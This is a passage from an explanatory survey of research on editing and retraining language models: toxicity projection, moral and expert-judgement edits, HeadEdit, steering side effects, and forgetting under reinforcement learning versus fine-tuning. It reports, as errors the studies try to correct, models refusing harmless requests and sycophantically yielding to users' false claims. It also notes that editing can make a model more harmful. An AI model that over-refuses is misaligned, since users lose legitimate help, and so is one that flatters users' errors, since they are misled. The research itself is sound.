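The edit is sensitive to its setup. Without centring, toxicity on GPT-2 medium fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead of layers 15 to 24 raised toxicity from the original 48.0% to 74.6%.

### What happens when labels are wrong

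People often disagree about which text is worse, so the researchers swapped the labels in some of the pairs. With half of 500 pairs swapped, GPT-2 medium's toxicity was 51.4% after DPO, slightly higher than before training, whereas ProFS still reduced it from the original level to 28.2%.

Swapping a label reverses the sign of a row. In the example above, (0, 3, 4) becomes (0, −3, −4), which lies on the same line, so SVD returns the same direction. The only change comes from μ, because some toxic texts now enter the non-toxic average. This has little effect because the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction.

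ProFS therefore tolerates swapped labels, and would delete nearly the same directions even if every label were wrong. It lowers toxicity because the test prompts push the model towards the toxic end of those directions, not because the labels tell it which text is bad. It does need well-matched pairs, though. If the toxic texts were also consistently more informal, for example, ProFS could delete informality as well.

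This also limits what a model can learn from ProFS. If the support company supplied pairs in which one answer endorses a false claim and the other corrects it, ProFS would remove the difference between endorsing and correcting but could not favour the correction. DPO would use the labels to make corrections more likely.

### Tests on newer models

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models, again with 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. They also tested their own method, GLOSS, which pools candidate directions from all layers and keeps those that best match a list of offensive words. It then removes one shared set of directions from the layers it edits. Each cell again gives toxicity in per cent, then perplexity.

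| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 45.2 / 10.6 | 39.2 / 11.3 | 31.7 / 12.5 | 25.3 / 11.4 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 46.9 / 9.7 | 29.2 / 9.9 | 22.7 / 10.8 | 21.4 / 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42.7 / 9.7 | 27.5 / 10.7 | 29.6 / 11.6 | 24.5 / 11.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 42.4 / 15.8 | 29.1 / 15.2 | 23.1 / 18.8 | 22.8 / 17.4 |

ProFS again beat DPO on most models, but it had the highest perplexity in every comparison. On a second set of prompts, ProFS beat DPO on two models and did slightly worse on the other two. Its advantage over DPO therefore only partly carries over, and the harm to performance on ordinary text is clearer than in the original tests.

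Duan and colleagues also deleted random directions as a control. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, this left toxicity at 46.2% and raised perplexity to 13.8, so the choice of directions matters. They found several distinct toxic directions across the layers, and deleting more of them lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity.

Having the models check their own drafts for harmful content is much simpler than these edits and worked about as well. Toxicity fell to between 24.2% and 27.6%, with almost no change in perplexity. This method beat ProFS on two of the four models, but it requires extra computation for every answer.

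Other variants change how the edit finds or removes a direction. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) averages the activations for toxic and non-toxic text, then subtracts a rank-one matrix based on the difference between the two averages. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and removes an adjustable fraction of the toxic part while the model generates text. At half strength, the insult in the earlier example would become (5, 1.5, 2) and the complaint (5, 4.1, −1.2). The useful summary would lose less, but some of the insult would remain.

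### Preferences other than toxicity

Uppaal and colleagues also tested ProFS and DPO on broader preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With 500 preference pairs on the 7-billion-weight Mistral, GPT-4o mini rated the ProFS model's answers better than the original model's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the DPO model's. In a later web summary, they explain that this edit had to delete more directions than the toxicity edit because harmlessness is a more complex behaviour.

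On another dataset, which divides harm into 19 categories, the ProFS model's win rate over the original ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. A rate of 50% would mean no preference, so the edit barely helped with mental manipulation. A win doesn't guarantee a safe answer. When a user asked how to build a fake banking site, the edited model replied that it was impossible, then that the user would probably succeed, and then that they would probably get caught. The judge preferred this to the original model's answer.

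There is little independent evidence on broader safety. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) left out ProFS because it mainly targets toxic language, while the study's safety tests concern refusals of harmful requests. The study did test related methods that change activations, which tended to improve truthfulness and reduce bias but often made models somewhat less useful in general. One of these methods used a linear projection for truthfulness and a non-linear version for bias, each with its own training examples.

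A few linear directions therefore seem to capture much of a model's use of offensive language. Capturing harmlessness requires more directions, and some preferences may not fit a linear subspace. A company changing several behaviours by projection would probably need a separate set of directions for each, and deleting each set could also remove useful content.

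## Editing moral choices, expert judgement and sycophancy

A factual edit has an obvious target, the model's answer about one subject. Honesty, or a readiness to contradict users, affects answers about every subject, so it's less clear what an editor should rewrite. One approach is to edit a single instance of the behaviour and test whether the change carries over to other instances.

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, edited models using one simple statement per behaviour, such as a fact to learn or a stereotype to drop (for example, that researchers are coldhearted). They tested the edited model on longer, more natural text. They also limited how much its average loss in predicting ordinary text could rise, to 0.001% in the strictest case. On the Pythia models, MEMIT did worse than LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains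 small added matrices and freezes the original weights. The gains were small even for the researchers' own method, which needs a specially designed type of model. In one comparison, it improved success rates by 4.8%, while the next best method improved them by 0.3%.

### Editing a moral choice

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied existing editors to moral behaviour by writing it in the same form as a fact, with a subject and an object. In one kind of edit, the subject is a situation and the object is what the model would do in it. In the other, the subject is an action and the object is a moral judgement of it.

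For the first kind of edit, the researchers had GPT-4.1 condense each situation into a phrase and write an open question about it, so that the model being edited would answer without a list of options. In one scenario, a student tells teammates who did what in a group project. The phrase is "discussing group project contributions", and the test question is how the model would behave when doing that. After a successful edit, the model answers that it would give its teammates credit.

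The benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. They range from everyday social norms, through clear moral judgements and scenes from text-based games, to dilemmas with no obvious right answer. The main comparison covered three methods:

- ROME
- FT-M, which fine-tunes selected layers
- in-context editing, which puts the desired behaviour in the prompt and leaves the weights alone

Huang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models this way, and used in-context editing alone on 20 proprietary ones.

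ROME and FT-M were highly effective at changing behaviour in the edited scenario, while the results of in-context editing varied. A single edit could also shift a model's moral accuracy (the share of its answers that match the datasets' labels) on scenarios the edit didn't mention. The same technique can make a model's behaviour more or less harmful.

Huang and colleagues' formal objective requires the model's behaviour to stay the same on every input outside the edited set. By this definition, the wider shift in moral accuracy is a failure of locality, although a company that wanted a more honest assistant would call it generalisation.

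Moral accuracy also can't show what has changed inside the model. The edit may have affected how the model weighs other people's interests, or just made one kind of answer more likely. The labels for the hardest dilemmas are also open to dispute. In one scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the dataset labels refusal as the good action.

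General knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. After ROME edits towards better behaviour, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 62.2% to 61.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 85.2% to 84.5% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and rose from 33.0% to 33.1% on general knowledge, averaged over five edits. Its arithmetic score fell from 99.6% to 99.4%, but this result deserves little weight because the starting score is implausibly high for a model of this size. The other scores suggest that a single edit does little harm to general ability, but ROME's factual edits usually damaged it only after dozens had accumulated.

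### Editing in an expert's judgement

Professional judgement is a harder target because experts often disagree about the right answer. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored patent-based business proposals on six criteria, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues then tested whether AlphaEdit could make the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 give the same scores as each expert.

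The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version gave exactly the expert's score. The experts appear in order of how well the unedited model matched them.

| Expert | Unedited | Examples in the prompt | LoRA | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 |
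| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| Average | 16.1 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 29.4 |

AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five of the nine experts, but by less than two points for four of those five. LoRA sometimes won by much more, such as almost 26 points for expert D. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing works for small calibrations when an expert's scores are already close to the model's, and that larger gaps need fine-tuning. This is plausible because AlphaEdit restricts the size and direction of its updates.

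That explanation fits the results for C and D, the two experts farthest from the model, but not those for A and B, the two closest. Editing gained nothing for A, and for B it did much worse than LoRA or a few examples in the prompt. AlphaEdit's five wins all came at middle distances from the base model, so distance is at most part of the reason.

The table may also overstate AlphaEdit's accuracy. In a separate analysis, Lin and colleagues averaged the nine experts' results after each successive edit. Accuracy rose from 16.1% to 21.7% with the first edit, peaked at 25.4% after six and then fluctuated. The average in the table is higher than that peak, perhaps because it uses the best number of edits for each expert. With the same number of edits for every expert, AlphaEdit would do slightly worse than putting examples in the prompt.

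Giving the editor more information about an expert usually reduced accuracy. The scores above come from edits that described only the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, and helped only expert A. Adding worked explanations too still left seven experts below their original scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that their explanations, written after scoring, were partly rationalisations. The longer text may instead have been harder for AlphaEdit to use, since the method was designed for short facts.

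Editing improved accuracy much more on some criteria than on others. At the best point in the editing sequence, accuracy on technical validity had risen from 18.2% to 44.5%, but accuracy on innovativeness had risen only from 1.2% to 6.6%. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of the evidence for each criterion is in the proposal itself. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because judging it often requires outside knowledge, yet accuracy on it rose from 20.2% to 41.2%.

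The experts weren't consistent either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were unchanged, so LoRA's average of 33.3% looks fairly good by comparison. But the experts' other scores all moved by only one point, while the edited model was off by two or more points 41.6% of the time. The rescored sample may have been very small, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%.

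### HeadEdit: changing the decision and not the weights

Correcting sycophancy may not require giving the model new knowledge. If a support assistant has learned the refund period but still agrees with a customer who gets it wrong, the fault could lie in how it turns that knowledge into an answer. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to correct this step in *HeadEdit*, which freezes every weight and adjusts the calculation that chooses the first token of the answer.

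A language model ends by multiplying its final vector, *h*, by the unembedding matrix, *W<sub>U</sub>*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. HeadEdit works as follows:

1. Collect prompts on which the model made the error, and pair each bad answer with a good one.
2. Run the model on both answers and subtract the good answer's final vector from the bad one's.
3. Subtract the average difference from all the differences, then use SVD to find the main directions in what remains. The researchers keep between one and eight of them, as the columns of *V*.
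4. When the model starts a new answer, rescale the part of *h* that lies along those directions before calculating the scores, *z*′.

$$z' = W_U\,(I - \alpha V V^{\top})\,h$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit. A value of 0.5 halves that part of *h*, a value of 1 removes it, and a value above 1 reverses it. Mathematically, this is the same as using a different unembedding matrix for one token, but the stored matrix never changes.

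Suppose the final vector has two coordinates, which are the scores for "Yes" and "No", and *V* points along the first. A customer's false claim produces (3, 2), so the assistant says "Yes". With α at 0.5, the scores become (1.5, 2) and it says "No". A true claim produces (3, 0.5), which becomes (1.5, 0.5), so the assistant still confirms it. But with α at 1, the true claim gives (0, 0.5) and the assistant wrongly disputes it. A developer therefore has to choose α by testing both true and false claims.

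Step 3 can also discard what the developer wants to change. In the earlier example for ProFS, the differences between toxic and non-toxic text were (10, 3, 4) and (−10, 3, 4). Subtracting their average, (0, 3, 4), removes the insult and leaves only the common-word coordinate. He and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with tool calls on Llama. In one comparison, the model kept 97.5% of needed tool calls when they included the average difference as one of eight directions, up from 94.0% without it.

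### Both sides of each decision

The researchers tested three errors: calling a tool without needing one, refusing harmless requests, and giving up a correct answer when the user disputes it or suggests a false one. They used versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 3 or 4 billion weights. The table gives percentages before and after HeadEdit, together with the correct behaviour that each correction could damage.

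| Behaviour | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool it doesn't need | 97.8 → 52.9 | 32.2 → 18.8 | 100.0 → 68.3 |
| Calls a tool it needs | 99.7 → 80.9 | 42.2 → 38.7 | 98.3 → 86.6 |
| Answers harmless requests | 57.3 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 69.5 | 90.8 → 93.1 |
| Refuses unsafe requests | 70.5 → 70.5 | 72.7 → 72.7 | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Resists a user's false claim | 37.8 → 47.1 | 25.9 → 31.5 | 48.2 → 51.8 |
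| Accepts a user's valid correction | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The results were best for refusals. On the test set, all three models answered more harmless requests, and none refused fewer unsafe ones overall. The researchers had chosen settings that preserved refusals of unsafe requests on a separate development set.

HeadEdit removed many unnecessary tool calls but also some necessary ones. Overall accuracy still rose on every model, most clearly on Qwen3, from 57.0% to 66.1%. He and colleagues counted a call as necessary only if the unedited model had got the task wrong without the tool, so an edited model that skips such a call will probably give a wrong answer.

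The sycophancy result is the least complete. The user was wrong in every test case, so a model that rejected all corrections would have passed every one. For the support assistant, a proper test would include customers who point out real mistakes. The improvement was also modest. After the edit, Qwen3 still gave in to the user in more than half of the cases and Gemma 3 in more than two-thirds.

Training did better on this task. He and colleagues used the same pairs to train LoRA matrices with DPO, which raised factual accuracy under pressure to 53.0% on Qwen3 and 61.0% on Llama, compared with 47.1% and 49.4% for HeadEdit. HeadEdit was more accurate on tool use for all three models, and on refusals for two of them. Adding HeadEdit to the DPO-trained models without further tuning improved accuracy in six of nine cases. But it also raised the share of unsafe requests that the DPO-trained Qwen3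 answered from 25.0% to 38.6%, so the safe result for refusals did not hold when the methods were combined.

Some evidence suggests that the models already had the information they needed. Qwen3 called a tool almost every time, but a linear classifier could predict from its final vector whether a tool was necessary. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. This fell to 81% when it used only HeadEdit's eight directions, compared with 71% for eight random directions. HeadEdit also repaired 57% of errors when both classifiers were right and 16% when both were wrong. It therefore seems to work better when the relevant information is present, and can't be expected to supply knowledge the model lacks.

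HeadEdit had no measurable effect on generation speed. Fifty pairs were enough to improve Qwen3 on refusals, though the gains became more stable with about 400 to 550. HeadEdit mostly preserved general ability, but the sycophancy setting lowered Qwen3's score on a mathematics test by 5.2 points and raised its score on graduate-level science questions by 3.8.

### How changing one disposition moves others

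HeadEdit's tests cover the opposite side of the same decision, but changing one disposition can also affect others that seem separate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured this across 67 behaviours, including empathy, asking for clarification, strictness in refusing and correcting a user's misconception. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Unlike HeadEdit, it intervenes in a middle layer and at every token.

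For each behaviour, the researchers took about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. They steered two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model along the resulting directions, at five strengths and on 96 prompts. A separate language model rated each response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers calculated how much each rating changed as the steering became stronger. Between 47 and 52 of the directions, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and the side-effect results cover only those directions.

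Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. Most changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were large. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers reduced the use of examples by 0.92 points. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A company that steers its assistant to be more concise should therefore also expect fewer explanations and suggestions.

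The side effects often depended on which of two behaviours was steered. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. Developers sometimes look for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, but that angle is the same whichever behaviour they steer. The best measure of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A large angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

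Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered text. They trained one linear map to predict how activations change between the steered layer and a later one, and a linear probe to recognise each behaviour at the later layer. For a steering vector *v<sub>i</sub>*, a map *W* and a probe *r<sub>j</sub>*, the forecast effect on behaviour *j* is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)^{\top} r_j$$

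Steering should strengthen the behaviour if the number is positive and weaken it if the number is negative. Swapping the two behaviours changes the forecast, as it must to match the measurements.

The forecasts are useful but far from precise. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39. A perfect ordering would score 1, but measurement noise limits the achievable score to about 0.8 to 0.9. For the tenth of effects forecast to be largest, the method got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The simple angle measure was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the difference between the two methods from chance. The new method's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better overall and covers behaviours that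 have no working steering vector.

The forecasts are less good at identifying the largest side effects. The top tenth of forecasts included only 18% to 23% of the top tenth of measured effects. A behaviour's average sensitivity to other steering vectors predicted the size of effects better, but measuring that average requires steering the model many times first. All the measurements depend on a language model's ratings. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing those ratings, agreement met the study's standard on only four.

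A forecast could help the support company decide which behaviours to test first. The company would still have to run the steered assistant on its own customers' questions, because most of the largest changes could be missing from the top of the forecast's list. The same method wouldn't directly forecast the effects of a ROME edit or HeadEdit, which change different parts of the calculation.

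## How much reinforcement learning forgets in controlled experiments

In 2025, three teams compared reinforcement learning with SFT, the other common way to retrain a model, and all found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. These comparisons are the best evidence on how much reinforcement learning disturbs a model, which is a concern because it usually adjusts all of the weights, whereas an edit can change a single matrix. The teams disagree about why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The reason matters in practice because, if the benefit comes from one ingredient of reinforcement learning, a method that has the same ingredient but needs less compute might do as well.

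All three teams chose tasks with answers that a program can check, and mainly used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty.

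### What the models gained and lost

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on one new task at a time, either mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting in the language model with six standard tests, including ones for common sense, general knowledge and programming. For the robot model, they checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

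A fair comparison is difficult because harder training usually teaches more and also erases more. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tests hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old skills at first but lost them quickly as accuracy rose. Larger models did not help, as Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

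In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model learned to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers then tested it on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety datasets. For SFT, they used only the correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama. Each cell in the table gives the points gained on the new task, then the average points lost on the old tests. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO.

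| Model and method | Arithmetic puzzle | General knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
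| Qwen 2.5, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

SFT taught instruction-following better than GRPO did, but it made Llama forget much of what it could do before. On the puzzle, GRPO improved performance more than twice as much as SFT, with no average loss in other abilities. In general conversation, an automatic judge preferred the original Llama's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This rate fell to zero after SFT on the puzzle, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

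A score of zero probably means that the model had stopped writing ordinary replies, which is different from losing the knowledge behind them. Shenfeld and colleagues worried about the same ambiguity in their own tests, so they also compared how models represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a measure where 1 means no change, their model scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, so SFT had changed more than the format of the answers.

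Both studies taught each model a single new task, but a company that revises its assistant every month needs to know what happens after a series of updates. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that accepts images and text on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. The table gives scores in per cent after the last set. Joint SFT trained on all seven sets at once.

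| Test | Before | SFT in sequence | GRPO in sequence | Joint SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.9 |
| Science questions (learned first) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Geometry | 37.7 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| Pathology images | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 61.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 33.2 |

By the end of the series, the score on a task had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its best with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. SFT on all the tasks at once lowered general knowledge almost as much as SFT on them in sequence, so most of that loss came from SFT itself rather than from training on one task after another.

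The same table shows where reinforcement learning falls short. SFT did far better than GRPO on the pathology images, perhaps because the original model seldom answered those questions correctly, leaving GRPO little to reward. GRPO also hardly improved on geometry, so it may have been stable there partly because it learned so little. Another reinforcement learning algorithm, ReMax, lost 12.1 points on general knowledge, close to the loss from joint SFT.

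Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, which could explain some of the difference. The other two studies suggest that the learning rate probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues searched similar ranges of learning rates for both methods. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for one form of SFT, the model forgot less but never became as accurate on the new task as it did with the higher rate, even after five times as many passes through the data.

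The pattern held in smaller experiments by Lai and colleagues with two other image models and with a text-only Qwen 2.5. A 3-billion-weight model that learned three tasks lost 4.4 points on average with SFT and 0.4 with GRPO. Mixing in old examples at a ratio of 25% reduced SFT's loss only to 2.8 points, while GRPO was trained without any old examples.

### The closest correct policy

Shenfeld and colleagues explain their result with the KL divergence. A task usually has many good solutions, and in their account reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model by this measure, whereas SFT moves the model toward its training answers, however far they are from the original model's outputs.

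Suppose a model answers a certain question wrongly with probability 0.6, gives correct answer A with probability 0.3 and gives correct answer B with probability 0.1. For the support assistant, the wrong answer might endorse the 90-day refund claim, A might be a blunt correction and B a friendly one. Any mixture of A and B earns full reward. The divergence of the new policy from the old is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

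If the new policy drops the wrong answer and keeps A and B in their old proportions, their probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Both grow by a factor of 2.5, so the divergence is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). SFT on friendly corrections alone also makes the model always correct, but it moves the policy much further. B rises from 0.1 to 1, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

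Among policies that are always correct, the one with the smallest KL(new‖old) keeps the old model's relative probabilities for the correct answers. Sampling answers from the old model and discarding the wrong ones gives the same policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this and show that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 amounts to repeatedly discarding the wrong answers and fitting the model to the rest. Under certain conditions, this process ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(new‖old) that the model can represent.

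Those conditions include a mathematically convenient family of policies, which neural networks don't generally form, and a nearly exact fit at each round, whereas real training takes small steps. The model writes answer A three times as often as B, so training reinforces A more often and would probably make A more likely relative to B. Even a policy that always gives answer A is only 1.20 nats from the old one, far closer than a policy that always gives B.

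The theorem concerns KL(new‖old), but KL(old‖new), which averages over the old model's answers, best predicted forgetting in the experiments. The two can differ greatly. In the example, KL(old‖new) is infinite for any policy that never gives the wrong answer, because the old model often gave it. A real model gives every answer some probability, so the last column below assumes that each rejected answer keeps a probability of 1%.

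| New policy | KL(new‖old), nothing left on rejected answers | KL(old‖new), 1% left on each |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in their old proportions | 0.92 | 2.09 |
| A alone | 1.20 | 2.33 |
| B alone | 2.30 | 3.25 |

Both directions rank the three policies the same way, so the mismatch between the theorem and the measurement matters little here. It could matter more in a model with many possible answers.

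### How well the divergence predicts forgetting

To test the idea thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a very small image-recognition network. The network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so any even label was correct for a 4. They trained it on this task and on pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

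KL(old‖new), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, with one curve fitting both SFT and reinforcement learning. KL(new‖old) explained 93%. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure, which suggests that a small change to the weights does not guarantee little forgetting. In the language models, KL(old‖new) explained 71%.

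This correlation could arise without the divergence causing the forgetting. Experiments that changed SFT's training labels give better evidence. The researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions, and SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. The choice of training answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

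Chen and colleagues also measured KL(old‖new) on their language models and found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. As the theory predicts, GRPO had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in all six comparisons they list. The two forms of SFT they tried fit the theory less well. On general knowledge, one SFT version of a small Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points, while another had a divergence of 9.2 and lost 11.9 points.

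The divergence is also hard to compare between tasks. After GRPO on the arithmetic puzzle, a small Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 but lost nothing on the old tests. A company couldn't set one safe limit on the divergence for every update. It could use the divergence to choose between candidate versions trained on the same prompts, which requires no old data.

### Fresh answers, negative examples or selective updates

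Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's current answers, makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely, and often includes a KL penalty. The penalty is the easiest of these to rule out as the main cause of the difference in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues left it out, and Chen and colleagues got similar results with and without it, except when training Llama models to follow instructions.

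The penalty is still useful. Without it, Lai and colleagues had to restart training several times during the later tasks. The resulting model did about as well on the seven tasks as the one trained with the penalty, but it did worse on a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. When the model reasoned before answering, training without the penalty lowered its score on this test from 86.6% to 74.2%, while training with the penalty raised it to 88.5%.

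Shenfeld and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study by Lai and colleagues credited negative examples. They tested that explanation on the chemistry questions with four algorithms, chosen to separate negative examples from on-policy data:

| Training answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
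| Fixed in advance | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, did badly, while 1–0 REINFORCE, which only imitates the model's own correct answers, did well. We would expect the reverse if negative examples were what reduced forgetting. The experiment is clean, but it covers only one task and one 3-billion-weight model. The result also fits the DINM comparison, in which SFT and DPO on fixed answers both ruined Mistral's question answering.

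Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing REINFORCE, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare an answer with others from its group. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in every case but forgot similarly little on general knowledge and the puzzle. On instructions it forgot more than GRPO with both models, losing 7.7 points versus 3.4 with Llama and 2.9 versus 0.2 with Qwen. The details of the algorithm can therefore still affect forgetting on some tasks.

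In the 2026 version of their study, Lai and colleagues emphasise selective updates. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't keep training on questions that the model has mastered or can't yet solve. SFT trains the model towards the given answer in either case. As evidence, they show that training on questions the model could sometimes answer was stable, while training only on questions it never answered helped at first and then did harm.

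One of their own results fits poorly with this explanation. When they removed questions that the model failed on every attempt before training, leaving about half of the data, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. It should have stayed about the same if those questions had contributed nothing. Perhaps some of them became solvable during training and then helped to preserve related skills. Lai and colleagues describe their explanation as empirically motivated and unproven.

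Selective updating may also be more a consequence of on-policy data than a competing explanation. If a model learns to imitate a large random sample of its own answers, the updates to its weights cancel out on average, because it already gives those answers in those proportions. So even 1–0 REINFORCE barely changes a model once all its answers are correct.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how fresh the answers are. Chen and colleagues had each model write five answers per prompt before training, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. One small Llama model lost 34.6 points on the old tests after learning general knowledge this way, although under the KL account the method should have been nearly ideal, because it samples from the closest correct policy. With so few answers per prompt, SFT probably kept raising the probability of those particular texts long after the model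 had learned to answer correctly. In the earlier example, a single sample of B would pull the model towards B alone.

In tests on two Qwen models and two tasks, SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of ordinary SFT. For the support company, this is the most useful finding in the three studies. The company could generate answers in batches, discard the bad ones, train on the rest with SFT and repeat, without running a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it would still need a reliable way to recognise bad answers.

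Chen and colleagues also offer another explanation of why on-policy data helps. Here, KL divergence compares the model being trained with an ideal policy that has both the old skills and the new one. SFT minimises KL(ideal‖trained), and reinforcement learning minimises KL(trained‖ideal). SFT's objective penalises the model for missing any answer that the ideal policy gives, so it might seem better at preserving old skills.

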